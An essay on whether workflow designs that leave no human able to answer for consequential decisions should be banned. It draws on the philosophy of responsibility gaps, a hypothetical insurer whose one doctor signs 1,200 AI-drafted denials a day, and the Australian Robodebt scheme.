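# Should workflow designs that leave no human accountable be prohibited?

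## What it means for a workflow to leave no one accountable

A workflow design is the arrangement of tasks, approvals, time limits and powers through which people and software together make decisions. Insurers, banks, hospitals and public agencies all use them. The software used to do calculations and keep records. More recently it began sorting cases, and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction) now draft whole decisions and the reasons for them. Organisations that automate this far usually keep some people in the process, but they can still end up with no one who both understands a given decision and can change it.

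An *unaccountable design* is a workflow design that leaves no human with both the authority and the capacity to answer for a consequential decision. Authority is the recognised power to make, stop or reverse a decision. Capacity is the time, information and skill needed to understand it before it takes effect. A decision is consequential if it seriously affects a person's rights, health, livelihood or safety, or is hard to reverse. Some people think the law should forbid such designs, while others reply that someone is always responsible or that a ban would do more harm than good. Judging between these views requires knowing what kind of answering is meant, because people use several terms for it interchangeably.

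### The insurer's doctor

In a hypothetical example, a health insurer uses an AI agent to read claims and draft denials. The agent drafts 1,200 denials a day, and the insurer's rules require a doctor to sign each one before it goes out. The insurer employs one doctor for this, and she has six hours a day to do it, or 18 seconds per denial.

An informed review takes six minutes because she has to read the patient's record, compare it with the policy's terms and decide whether the reason in the draft is sound. At that pace she could review 60 files in a day, leaving 1,140 that the insurer also expects to be cleared by evening.

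On paper, the doctor may refuse any draft, and nobody will overrule her. She has the medical knowledge to understand any one of the files, but she cannot understand all of them, and she cannot tell from the outside of a file which 60 deserve the six minutes. The engineers who maintain the agent, by contrast, understand the system but have no authority over claims. One may call the doctor a nominal reviewer, a person whose approval goes on record but who lacks the capacity, or the real power, to decide otherwise.

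### Accountability, answerability, responsibility, liability

The most useful definition of accountability for this purpose comes from public administration research. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

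The actor first informs the forum, the forum then questions the actor, and finally the forum judges. Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. Bovens thinks it should, because without that possibility the actor only provides information. He prefers the milder word "consequences", though, because many ombudsmen can't formally punish anyone but still get redress for people.

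Suppose a patient in the invented example complains to a regulator, and the regulator asks the doctor why she refused the claim. She can produce her signature and the text of the draft. She can also spend her six minutes on the file and say whether the denial was correct. But that would be a new judgement, and it couldn't explain why she signed, because she had no reason concerning this patient when she did. Every element of the accountability relationship exists on paper, yet the doctor can't give the regulator an explanation of the decision.

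Even if the insurer published every log the agent writes, Bovens would not call the result accountability, because transparency does not by itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum. He also separates accountability from control, which is broader and includes orders and financial incentives that steer people without asking them to justify anything. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, says that the parties must agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standards, and that the one who owes the account must be able to give it. At the insurer, everybody agrees that the doctor owes the account, but she can't give it.

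Answerability is the part of accountability that concerns reasons. A person is answerable for a decision if she can give her own reasons for it and others may rightly ask her for them. She can be answerable without being to blame. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's well-known case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It still seems right that the driver should apologise to the family and explain what happened. Giubilini follows Maximilian Kiener's explanation that the driver is answerable because he had an obligation to guard against hitting people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it had no such obligation and owes no explanation. The doctor, like the driver, has a duty towards the people affected, so the patient may rightly ask for reasons, but the driver, unlike the doctor,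 can say what he saw and did.

Moral responsibility here means deserving praise or blame. Philosophers disagree about how it relates to accountability. Lechterman describes one view, that people can be accountable only for what they are responsible for, and contrasts it with Helen Nissenbaum's view that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a device has done. On Nissenbaum's view, the insurer's chief executive might be accountable for the denials without deserving blame for any of them.

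Liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer punishment, and it can exist without fault or understanding. A court could order the insurer to pay for the patient's treatment plus damages, which would matter a great deal to the patient, without any person ever having known why the claim failed. When people call such a design unaccountable, they do not usually mean that nobody will pay.

### The two conditions of responsibility

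Aristotle outlined the conditions for blame in *Nicomachean Ethics*. He held that acts done under compulsion or through ignorance are involuntary and call for pardon, sometimes pity. A voluntary act, in his view, must originate in the agent, who must be aware of the particular circumstances.

Modern philosophers speak of a control condition and an epistemic condition for moral responsibility. The first requires that the person could have made a difference to what happened. The second requires that she knew, or could reasonably have known, what was being done and what might follow. The usual reference is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* cite for the orthodox view that the two conditions are distinct, though some philosophers treat knowledge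 as part of control. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) draws on the same book for a practical test, which requires that the agent know the particular facts surrounding the action, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may plausibly need to be aware of to be responsible for an action: the action itself under a fitting description, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. In the entry's example, John presses a button on a gym wall, believing that it works the lights. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John knew that he was pressing a button but not that he was starting a treadmill, so at first sight he has an excuse. The doctor likewise knows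 that she is signing a denial but not that she is refusing an operation to a patient whose record shows that he needs it.

The doctor's case is harder than John's in one respect, because philosophers dispute how specific a person's foresight must be for her to be blamed. Some hold that she must believe that an event of exactly this kind could result, while others require only that she believe someone might come to harm. If even one draft in a hundred is wrong, the doctor signs twelve wrongful denials on an average day. She can hardly fail to suspect this, since with so many drafts she can be almost certain that some are wrong even if she doesn't know which. On the more lenient requirement, she may well deserve some blame for going along with the arrangement. But she still has nothing to tell the patient about his own file, and blaming her for taking part in the practice doesn't give him an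 adequate explanation of the decision.

### How a workflow defeats the conditions

The most obvious obstacle to knowledge is an opaque output. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes a doctor who uses a diagnostic system built on deep learning. She cannot explain the diagnosis to her patient because neither she nor, to an important extent, the system's designers can access how it tells a positive case from a negative one. A reviewer who can look at the same evidence and reach her own conclusion can still give her own reasons, however the machine arrived at its draft. The insurer's doctor could do that for any claim if she had six minutes to review it.

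Shortage of time is different because it undermines both conditions at once. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which a woman is travelling in a self-driving car when a small child runs into the road. Patchy sunlight delays the sensors, so the car asks her to take over with too little time left. She is formally the driver but has no adequate chance to see the danger and act. Eighteen seconds would be ample time for a driver to respond, but it is far too short to review a medical file.

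A workflow can also let people understand a decision but give them no control over it. In a variation on the invented example, the doctor has all the time she wants, but her screen offers only two buttons, one marked "approve" and one that sends the file back to her. She would understand each denial perfectly but could not stop any of them. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, warn of a subtler version, in which people lose track of their role in the chain of control. They remain "in the loop", or legally liable, but can no longer steer the system effectively.

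Finally, an organisation can divide work so finely that each person meets the conditions for a part of it and nobody meets them for the whole. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI. Decisions pass through many people, some of whom leave before the results of their ideas show, and conduct emerges from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identify the parties involved in a single automated car: the driver, the manufacturer, a company that supplies the digital systems, perhaps another that supplies the machine learning, other drivers whose journeys provide data, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. After a crash, each may truthfully say that they could not have predicted or prevented it.

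In Bovens's scheme, when many people contribute to an outcome, a forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. He considers individual accountability by far the most morally adequate. Holding the organisation to account is easier because the forum need not ask which official met which criteria for responsibility. Under the insurer's design, the company can still appear in court, but no individual can be held to account, at least for a single denial.

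The doctor has authority and the engineers have technical understanding, but even together they lack the six minutes needed to review the record. An engineer can explain how the agent weighs a record, but someone with authority must still read this one and determine whether it supports the denial.

### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap exists when it seems fitting to hold someone responsible for an outcome but no one meets the conditions. Matthias popularized the term in writing about machines that learn while they operate. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. The operating manual marks the boundary because it describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control. A machine that changes its own rules in use disrupts this division. In one of his examples,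 a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no one in the building decided it.

Matthias accepts that some harms are nobody's fault. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to travel, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. He worries about a growing class of machine actions for which we feel that justice requires someone to be responsible, but nobody had enough control to be. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

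The obvious remedy is to have a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer, because the system is meant for places where no expert is available, and if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. He does not account for organisations that supply an expert in name only. The insurer has a doctor for every denial, but at most 60 of the denials are verified.

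Matthias also treats supervision as impossible for two different reasons. Sometimes no human could do it, and sometimes it would be uneconomic. No one can follow in real time a computer that directs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, however much the owner spends. The insurer's 1,200 files, by contrast, need 120 hours of review a day, which is the work of 20 doctors at six hours each. The insurer could hire them, have the agent draft fewer denials, or let the denials wait. Its responsibility gap results from a decision about staffing and speed, so it has options beyond the two Matthias gave society, which were to give up the machine or accept the gap.

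Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced responsibility gaps long before machine learning. They also argue that the "responsibility gap" is not one problem but at least four, with different causes.

Matthias had in mind the *culpability gap*, in which wrongful harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. At the insurer, the doctor can point to having only 18 seconds, and the engineers to having no say over claims. It is less clear whether the managers who set the numbers have an excuse.

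The *moral accountability gap* arises when people can no longer explain to one another what they did and why. "Accountability" here covers everyday requests for an explanation as well as formal hearings, so its meaning is close to that of "answerability" above. The patient faces this gap whether the denial is correct or mistaken, because the doctor cannot explain it in either case.

The *public accountability gap* concerns officials, who owe explanations to a public forum. It applies to a private insurer only when the insurer administers a public scheme, and then the gap can be severe. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American states that ran welfare decisions through the systems of private contractors who could not or would not disclose why those systems had failed. They also describe how discretion in public agencies has moved from the officials who meet citizens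 to programmers and data analysts, whose work courts and the public seldom see.

An *active responsibility gap* arises when people who design, run or use a system don't realise that they have a duty to prevent future harm from it, or realise this but lack the ability or motivation to act. Both could happen at the insurer. Its engineers may sincerely believe that workload is a matter for the claims department, while the doctor knows that she ought to read the files but gives in to the pressure of her workload.

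These gaps need different remedies, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to what they call legal solutionism, the hope that new liability rules alone will solve the problem. If the insurer had to compensate every patient it wrongly refused, the victims would be better off and the managers might take more care, but the doctor would still have 18 seconds.

### Neighbouring cases

An unaccountable design is different from one that merely allows ordinary mistakes. If the doctor has 60 files and six minutes for each, she will sometimes misread a scan and refuse a claim that the insurer should have paid. The patient suffers the same harm as before, but the doctor can say what she saw and why she judged as she did, and a forum can tell her that she was wrong. The error rate therefore doesn't determine whether a design is accountable. An agent whose drafts were nearly always right would still leave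 its nominal reviewer with no reasons of her own, whereas mediocre but attentive doctors might err more often but could explain their decisions.

Negligence is harder to distinguish from such a workflow, because it can leave the same records. Imagine that the doctor with 60 files signs each in 18 seconds and goes home after 18 minutes. Her log shows the same time per file as the log of the doctor with 1,200, but she had time to read her files and the other doctor did not. Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not excuse a person who is at fault for being ignorant. John would have no defence if he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act or omission by which a person causes her own later ignorance. The negligent doctor commits one every time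 she skips a file that she had time to read. In the case of the doctor with 1,200 files, whoever set the number of files and the number of doctors had already guaranteed her ignorance.

A workflow can also have steps with no human and still have someone accountable. Software may collect the records, sort the claims and draft the letters unsupervised, and somebody can answer for each denial if a doctor with six minutes and the power to refuse decides it before it takes effect. Nobody needs to answer for an ordinary delay in an unsupervised lift, because a few minutes' wait is not a consequential decision. The insurer's process has a human at the decisive step but leaves no one accountable, and an inspector who checked only for her presence would pass it.

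Perhaps nobody at the insurer wanted this result. The managers may have wanted quick answers and lower costs, and they may have added the signature in good faith as a safeguard. But before the first claim went through, they had the figures showing that 1,200 denials would need an informed review of six minutes each, and that one doctor had six hours to do them. The reviews would have taken 120 hours, so the managers could have foreseen that most denials would go out without a person who could answer for them. May an organisation adopt a design when it can foresee this effect on accountability?

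## The case for a prohibition

Supporters of a prohibition answer that it may not, and that the law may step in to stop it. Their argument does not depend on how often the software makes mistakes:

1. A person subject to a consequential decision has a claim to an account of it from someone who understood it and could have decided otherwise.
2. Under an unaccountable design nobody can give that account, whether or not the decision did any harm.
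3. The operator's savings do not compensate the people who go without it.
4. So the law may forbid the design.

Different writers have supplied parts of this argument, and few would accept all of it. If its premises hold, a ban would be legitimate, but it could still be unwise because it might be too burdensome, or impossible to define or enforce.

### What the affected person can claim

The best-known argument related to the first premise comes from the ethics of war. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if a weapon that selects its own targets committed a war crime. He argued that no one could justly hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible. He also held that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, because respect for an enemy's life requires at least that much. He therefore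 concluded that it would be wrong for armies to use such weapons.

Christian List's condition, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), covers more than weapons but is less demanding. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) report in *Artificial agents* that List thinks regulators should permit powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if structures exist that make them fit to bear responsibility for what they do. He would hold AI systems to the same test, except that it is enough if their "legal representatives" can bear the responsibility. The insurer in the earlier example would probably pass, since it has a legal department and a patient can sue it. But the patient would still have no reasons for the refusal, so the first premise requires more than List's condition does.

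Sparrow observes that a human being who had done what the weapon did would immediately face a war crimes charge. List worries that all the humans behind an AI system may together bear less responsibility than one person would have borne for the same act. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accuse both men of an "anthropomorphic mistake" for taking a human being as the standard. A young child who causes harm deserves no blame, and nobody thinks that some blame is missing. This objection is strong against anyone who starts from the machine's act and then looks for a person to blame. It is much weaker against the first premise, which concerns what the insurer owes its patient. The insurer took on a duty to judge her claim, and it keeps that duty whatever it uses to judge it.

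It is harder to explain why the account must come from someone who understood the decision when it took effect. The patient could appeal, and a second doctor could spend six minutes on the file and give her proper reasons. That may be nearly all she needs if the only issue is a bill that the insurer can pay a week later, but it comes too late if she needed the operation last month. An appeal also helps only those who make one, and a patient who trusts the letter will not. So the premise is strongest where a decision takes effect at once and is hard to undo. Supporters of a ban should probably concede that a quick and genuine review on request would meet much of the claim in other cases.

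People have a claim to an account from a person when somebody has to judge their individual case, such as whether a medical record supports a refusal. Fixed rules do not create this claim. Nobody exercises judgement when a state pension starts on a person's birthday, but it would be odd to say that the pensioner lacks an account of it, because a legislature chose the rule in public and she can check for herself that it applies to her.

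### Correct decisions that nobody understood

Suppose that all 1,200 of the agent's denials on one day happen to be correct. According to the second premise, the insurer has still failed the patients. Similarly, a court that convicts a guilty man without hearing him wrongs him, even if a fair trial would have ended the same way. The patients' claim is weaker than a defendant's, but it is of the same kind. Neither the patients nor the doctor who signed the denials can tell whether a given denial is sound.

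The claim that the design fails every patient is overstated. If the doctor reviews 60 files properly and signs the rest unread, 60 patients have someone who can answer for the decision, though they don't know they are among the 60. The claim is more accurate when limited to patients whose files nobody read.

A patient whose refusal was correct may have lost little by not getting an explanation, especially if she would never have asked for one. Her loss alone seems too small to justify a legal ban. It matters more because nobody can tell the correct refusals from the wrong ones without doing the reviews that the design leaves out, so the insurer can't say that it withholds explanations only from people who have no use for them.

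In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham find a further wrong in the operator's own conduct. They describe agents who obscure their moral responsibility by having a technology or process act for them, which keeps others from demanding an account of the bad results. An insurer can use a doctor's signature this way. When a patient complains, the insurer points to the qualified doctor who approved the refusal, and the questions never reach the managers who gave her 18 seconds. Agency laundering requires a bad outcome and someone who benefits from the confusion, so it covers fewer cases than the second premise. It also presupposes that the managers were responsible all along, and opponents of a ban will say that the law should simply pursue them.

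### The duty of moral control

People can favour limits on design without believing in responsibility gaps, which are cases where blame is fitting but nobody can receive it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the idea of such a gap is incoherent. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can't be a reason to do what is impossible. In their view, either someone is to blame, perhaps a person who set things up earlier, or the event was an accident and blame was never fitting.

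They think the problem is one of control. An agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A *control gap* exists when an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, imitate. Their model case is the drunk driver, whose drinking makes him a greater danger to others than morality allows. A sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes has no such gap, because she posed only a risk that people may impose on each other. An agent therefore has a control gap if it poses a morally unacceptable risk, and the acceptable level may be lower for machines than for people.

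From this they derive a *duty of moral control*, an obligation to ensure there are no control gaps. They call it a second-order duty because fulfilling it puts an agent in a position to fulfil its other duties. For machines and organisations, the duty falls on the "enablers" who design, build, manage and regulate them, not the "operators" who carry out the daily work. Enablers can breach it before anything goes wrong, since a control gap can exist for years without causing an accident.

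Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply these ideas to organisations as well as machines, and one of their examples resembles the insurer. In that example, bad management puts too much pressure on staff, who then make mistakes. The staff have an excuse because they could not control the pressure, and the managers are to blame. The proposed remedies include giving operators meaningful control, which requires them to understand how a system functions and how they can influence it. Enablers can also build in safety barriers, or society can restrict where and how a system operates, in the extreme through legal rules that leave its users little or no discretion. A law against workflows like the insurer's would fit easily among these remedies.

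Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves reject Sparrow's conclusion as fatalist because it assumes that the risks of autonomous machines can't be reduced to an acceptable level. A prohibition on unaccountable designs doesn't require that assumption. The insurer could comply by hiring 19 more doctors, and it could keep using its agent.

Their duty supports a narrower ban than the four-step argument does. Because the duty concerns risk, the insurer might satisfy it without giving any patient an account, if the agent made fewer mistakes than careful doctors and few enough in absolute terms. Only the first premise covers that case. Where errors are likely and serious and nobody checks for them, both arguments support a ban, and a legislator could act on either.

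### Who saves and who pays

The third premise is about money. By employing one doctor where it needs 20, the insurer saves 19 salaries, while the patients bear the risk of the unread files. The insurer may say that it passes the saving on in lower premiums, and the welfare case against a ban relies on such gains. But every policyholder would gain a little, while the loss would fall on the few whom the insurer wrongly refused, and the lower premium would not pay for their operations.

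The third premise would apply much less strongly to a patient who chose a cheap insurance policy that plainly stated no doctor would read most claims, if a policy with proper reviews was also available at a price she could afford. It would still apply fully to a welfare claimant, who has no other agency to go to.

The saving may also be smaller than it appears. A doctor who must justify each refusal will notice if the agent keeps misreading the same kind of scan, because she won't be able to write the justification. If she only signs, she won't notice, so the agent will repeat the error and the insurer will record money it owed to patients as a saving.

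Public agencies must meet a stricter standard. They can take money from people who never chose to deal with them, but only when a statute allows it. An official who can't name the legal provision and the evidence behind a demand for payment has no right to make it, however little it cost to produce. An Australian agency dropped this requirement to save money.

### The Robodebt scheme

Australians on welfare had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, a magazine for computing professionals, the Department of Human Services checked these reports against tax office data. The department developed a new way of doing this, which became known as Robodebt. According to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, and the department began a pilot that year. The scheme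 sought supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights.

Averaging misrepresents anyone whose income varies. A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her $26,000, averaged over 26 fortnights, comes to $1,000 in each, so she seems to have hidden $13,000 of income while on benefits.

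An officer with her payslips would have seen the mistake within minutes, but the department had too few officers to check every case. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that the department expected 867,000 "interventions" over three years, or 289,000 a year, and had the resources for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. Officials could have had each case investigated by hand and used averaging only as a last resort. Mark Withnell, the general manager in charge of the proposal, knew that this would make the system "physically and economically untenable". So the department took the investigating officer out of the process. It used an online system to ask recipients to explain the discrepancy, sometimes years later, and averaged their income if they did not.

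The saving depended on removing that check. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece hostile to the scheme, puts the promised saving at $1 billion. Some officials saw the legal problem early. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned its sister department throughout January and February 2015 that the law would have to change. On 20 February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned the law might have to change. The proposal that later went to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging.

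Belinda Jones reports in *Fearful and forceless* that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. That averages about $4,000 each. A debt that size can ruin a poor household but seldom justifies hiring a lawyer. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. One of them was Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) says that in 2017 the welfare agency took $11,500 from her bank account without warning. The Royal Commission later heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

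The department had plenty of chances to find the error. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records that the department faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals also struck down averaging in many individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme nevertheless continued until 2019. In November of that year, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaging alone. A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

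A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, received 1,092 submissions, heard 115 witnesses and delivered her report in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in his statement on the report. In her preface, reprinted by the Tasmanian Times (2023), she wrote that she was surprised how little interest officials had taken in whether the scheme was lawful, and described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that it had no legal basis. Her 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* notes that the government had not created one a year later.

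Establishing what individuals had done took much longer. Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate because her inquiry had already examined the same matters. By then the Public Service Commissioner had found that seven current or former public servants had breached their obligations, and seven more inquiries were open, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. The anti-corruption commission later investigated all six people.

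The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report*, published in March 2026, concludes that Withnell engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Department of Social Services officers while they prepared the 2015 cabinet submission. It makes a similar finding about Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of that department, who misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had since been prime minister. Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* reports that the commission did not refer Withnell and Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. In a statement (2026), Morrison welcomed the report and said it rejected key findings the Royal Commission had made about him. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*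 (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, called for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.

Robodebt is an imperfect test of the case for a ban. The department used an inaccurate method without legal authority, and officials concealed this. A lawful and accurate scheme with just as few human checks would have done far less harm. The software was also easy to understand, since it relied on simple division by 26. A court declared the scheme unlawful without a rule requiring an accountable human, though that took four years.

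The affair is better evidence that errors last when nobody has to explain them. Tribunal members had to give reasons for each decision, and when they looked for reasons to uphold averaging they repeatedly found none. The department had set up the scheme so that none of its own staff had to look for any. On the anti-corruption commission's account, knowledge and authority were also separated at the top. Withnell knew how the scheme would work and misled others about it. The minister had the authority to stop it, but the Shepparton News reports the commission's finding that, because of shortcomings in the departments, he failed to realise the advice was misleading. Officials eventually had to answer for how they had promoted and defended the scheme, but nobody could have answered for the decision to take $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville, because no official had examined her case and judged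 that she owed it.

### When lives are at stake

Philosophers disagree about whether a ban should allow exceptions. Sparrow allows none for weapons. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, also writing about military AI, argue that people can tolerate a responsibility gap if the technology's overall benefits are great enough. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) prefer List's condition to this view. Yet they want hospitals to be able to use opaque diagnostic systems, provided that doctors, institutions and developers volunteer to take responsibility for errors that are not strictly their fault.

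They illustrate the problem with a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant. An AI system, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and orders no biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have followed his own judgement and been right.

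A ban on unaccountable designs need not cover this radiologist's case. He had time to study the image and could have ordered the biopsy. He can also give the family his own painful but honest reason, that the system had been right more often than he had. Matthias's lung cancer system is a harder case because it is meant for places without an expert. An absolute ban would forbid it, and patients there would get no diagnosis instead of one that nobody can explain. The benefits can be considerable. Lang and colleagues cite a system for reading mammograms that reduced false negatives by 9.4% and false positives by 5.7% compared with radiologists in the United States.

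It is hard to believe that these patients should lose the diagnosis because they have a claim to an account, and the argument for a ban doesn't imply that they should. Its third premise concerns savings to the operator. In the cancer clinic, the patients who go without an account are the ones who benefit, and the benefit is a better chance of survival. Under Robodebt, the gain was money, and it went to the treasury rather than to the people who went without an account.

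A ban that allows exceptions in such cases would still need to limit them firmly, since nearly every operator can describe its savings as a public benefit. It would be reasonable to require an operator to show that the benefit is very large, that it goes to the people subject to the decisions, and that no arrangement with an accountable person could deliver it. The clinic could show all three as long as it had no experts. The insurer would fail the last requirement, because it could hire more doctors or let some claims wait.

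### Decisions that scientists might keep for themselves

Some researchers have proposed much narrower limits, confined to their own profession. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, warn of a responsibility gap in science when researchers rely on AI agents whose results they can't check. A supervisor would not be fully responsible for a result that they lacked the training to verify or that was too complicated for any human to understand. They suggest that scientists might decide not to fully automate decisions about which proposals to fund and which articles to publish, because of the effects these decisions can have on science and society. They expect resistance because such a rule would make research less efficient, but they point out that society already regards some decisions, such as whether to kill people, as too serious to hand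 to machines.

Hosseini and colleagues would also reserve some entry-level laboratory work for people, though their reason here is that students need to learn. Their funding proposal is the closest to the case for a general ban. A refused grant can end a career, so the applicant can make the same claim to an explanation as the insurer's patient.

Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman propose reserving two roles for human scientists, even if AI could do both perfectly well. Their proposal appears in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), a collection of opposing views. The first role is choosing which problems to study. They argue that this choice depends on values that change over time, and that people should direct that change. Their example is that scientists no longer treat homosexuality as a disease. The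 second role is understanding nature. If a machine predicts nature accurately but no human understands why, then on their view basic science has missed its aim.

In the same collection, Eric Schulz and his co-authors reply that no such limit is necessary. They would let an AI system with a record of picking fruitful topics choose what to research, within the usual ethical and legal rules, because it is hard to know in advance which research will succeed. They may be right as far as the claim to an account goes. Choosing a research topic is not usually a decision about any particular person, so the machine's user owes nobody reasons in the way that the insurer owes them to a patient. Botvinick and Gershman's case rests on what science is for, and one could accept it while rejecting every premise of the argument for a general ban.

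Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, agree that humans should, with very few exceptions, control the direction of research. They are less worried about losing track of who is responsible. In their example, an AI system calculates how much weight a roof can bear but leaves out heavy snow, and the roof collapses, killing 50 people. They write that responsibility could fall on the people assigned to review the system's work, the developers who designed it or the company that sold it. They consider the problem manageable as long as people review the work at each stage and roles are clearly defined.

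## The view that someone is always responsible, or can be made so

Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald expect that an inquiry would find someone responsible for the collapsed roof, and several philosophers think the same is true of almost any harm that AI causes. Even when software does the work, people built it, bought it, approved it and switched it on. If one of them can always answer for the result, a law against unaccountable designs would forbid something that does not exist. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts reactions to the responsibility gap into those that doubt it exists, those that accept it without much concern, and those that treat it as a real worry. A ban would lose much of its point if either of the first two were right, or if someone could always step forward and take responsibility.

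### Control over the risk

The usual argument for a responsibility gap is that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can't control whether it kills a civilian, so it would be unfair to blame him if it does. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, report the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's reply that the commander controls the risk of harm, even if he doesn't control the harm itself, and that this is enough to hold him responsible. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground can't control whether a child picks it up, but we would still hold that person responsible.

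The insurer's managers are in a similar position. They can't control whether the agent wrongly refuses a particular patient's operation, but they decided that it would draft 1,200 denials a day and that one doctor would sign them. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci also traces responsibility back to whoever chose to delegate. Lang and colleagues illustrate his view with a hospital that lets software run a weighted lottery for scarce resources. On his view, the staff are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board. This seems right, but a lottery is an unusually easy case because the fairness of the draw is the only reason needed for choosing one patient over another. An insurer that refuses a claim on medical grounds has told the patient that there is a medical reason for the decision.

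Writers on war have concluded that people should insist on responsibility instead of banning machines. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that confidence scores and procedural checks can act as "a kind of moral car wash", letting leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not their own. It proposes reasserting the responsibilities of human command. The problem it describes is close to the agency laundering described earlier, but its remedy works best where a chain of command already exists and superiors can punish those who fail in their duties. Telling a commander or a doctor that she is responsible also does not give her more time to judge.

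Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but thinks they need not trouble us much. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, describes this position in order to attack it. Königs argues that a gap can plausibly arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, because a negligent manufacturer, programmer or operator is to blame however autonomously the machine behaved. People therefore still have an incentive to be careful, and the remaining cases are accidents.

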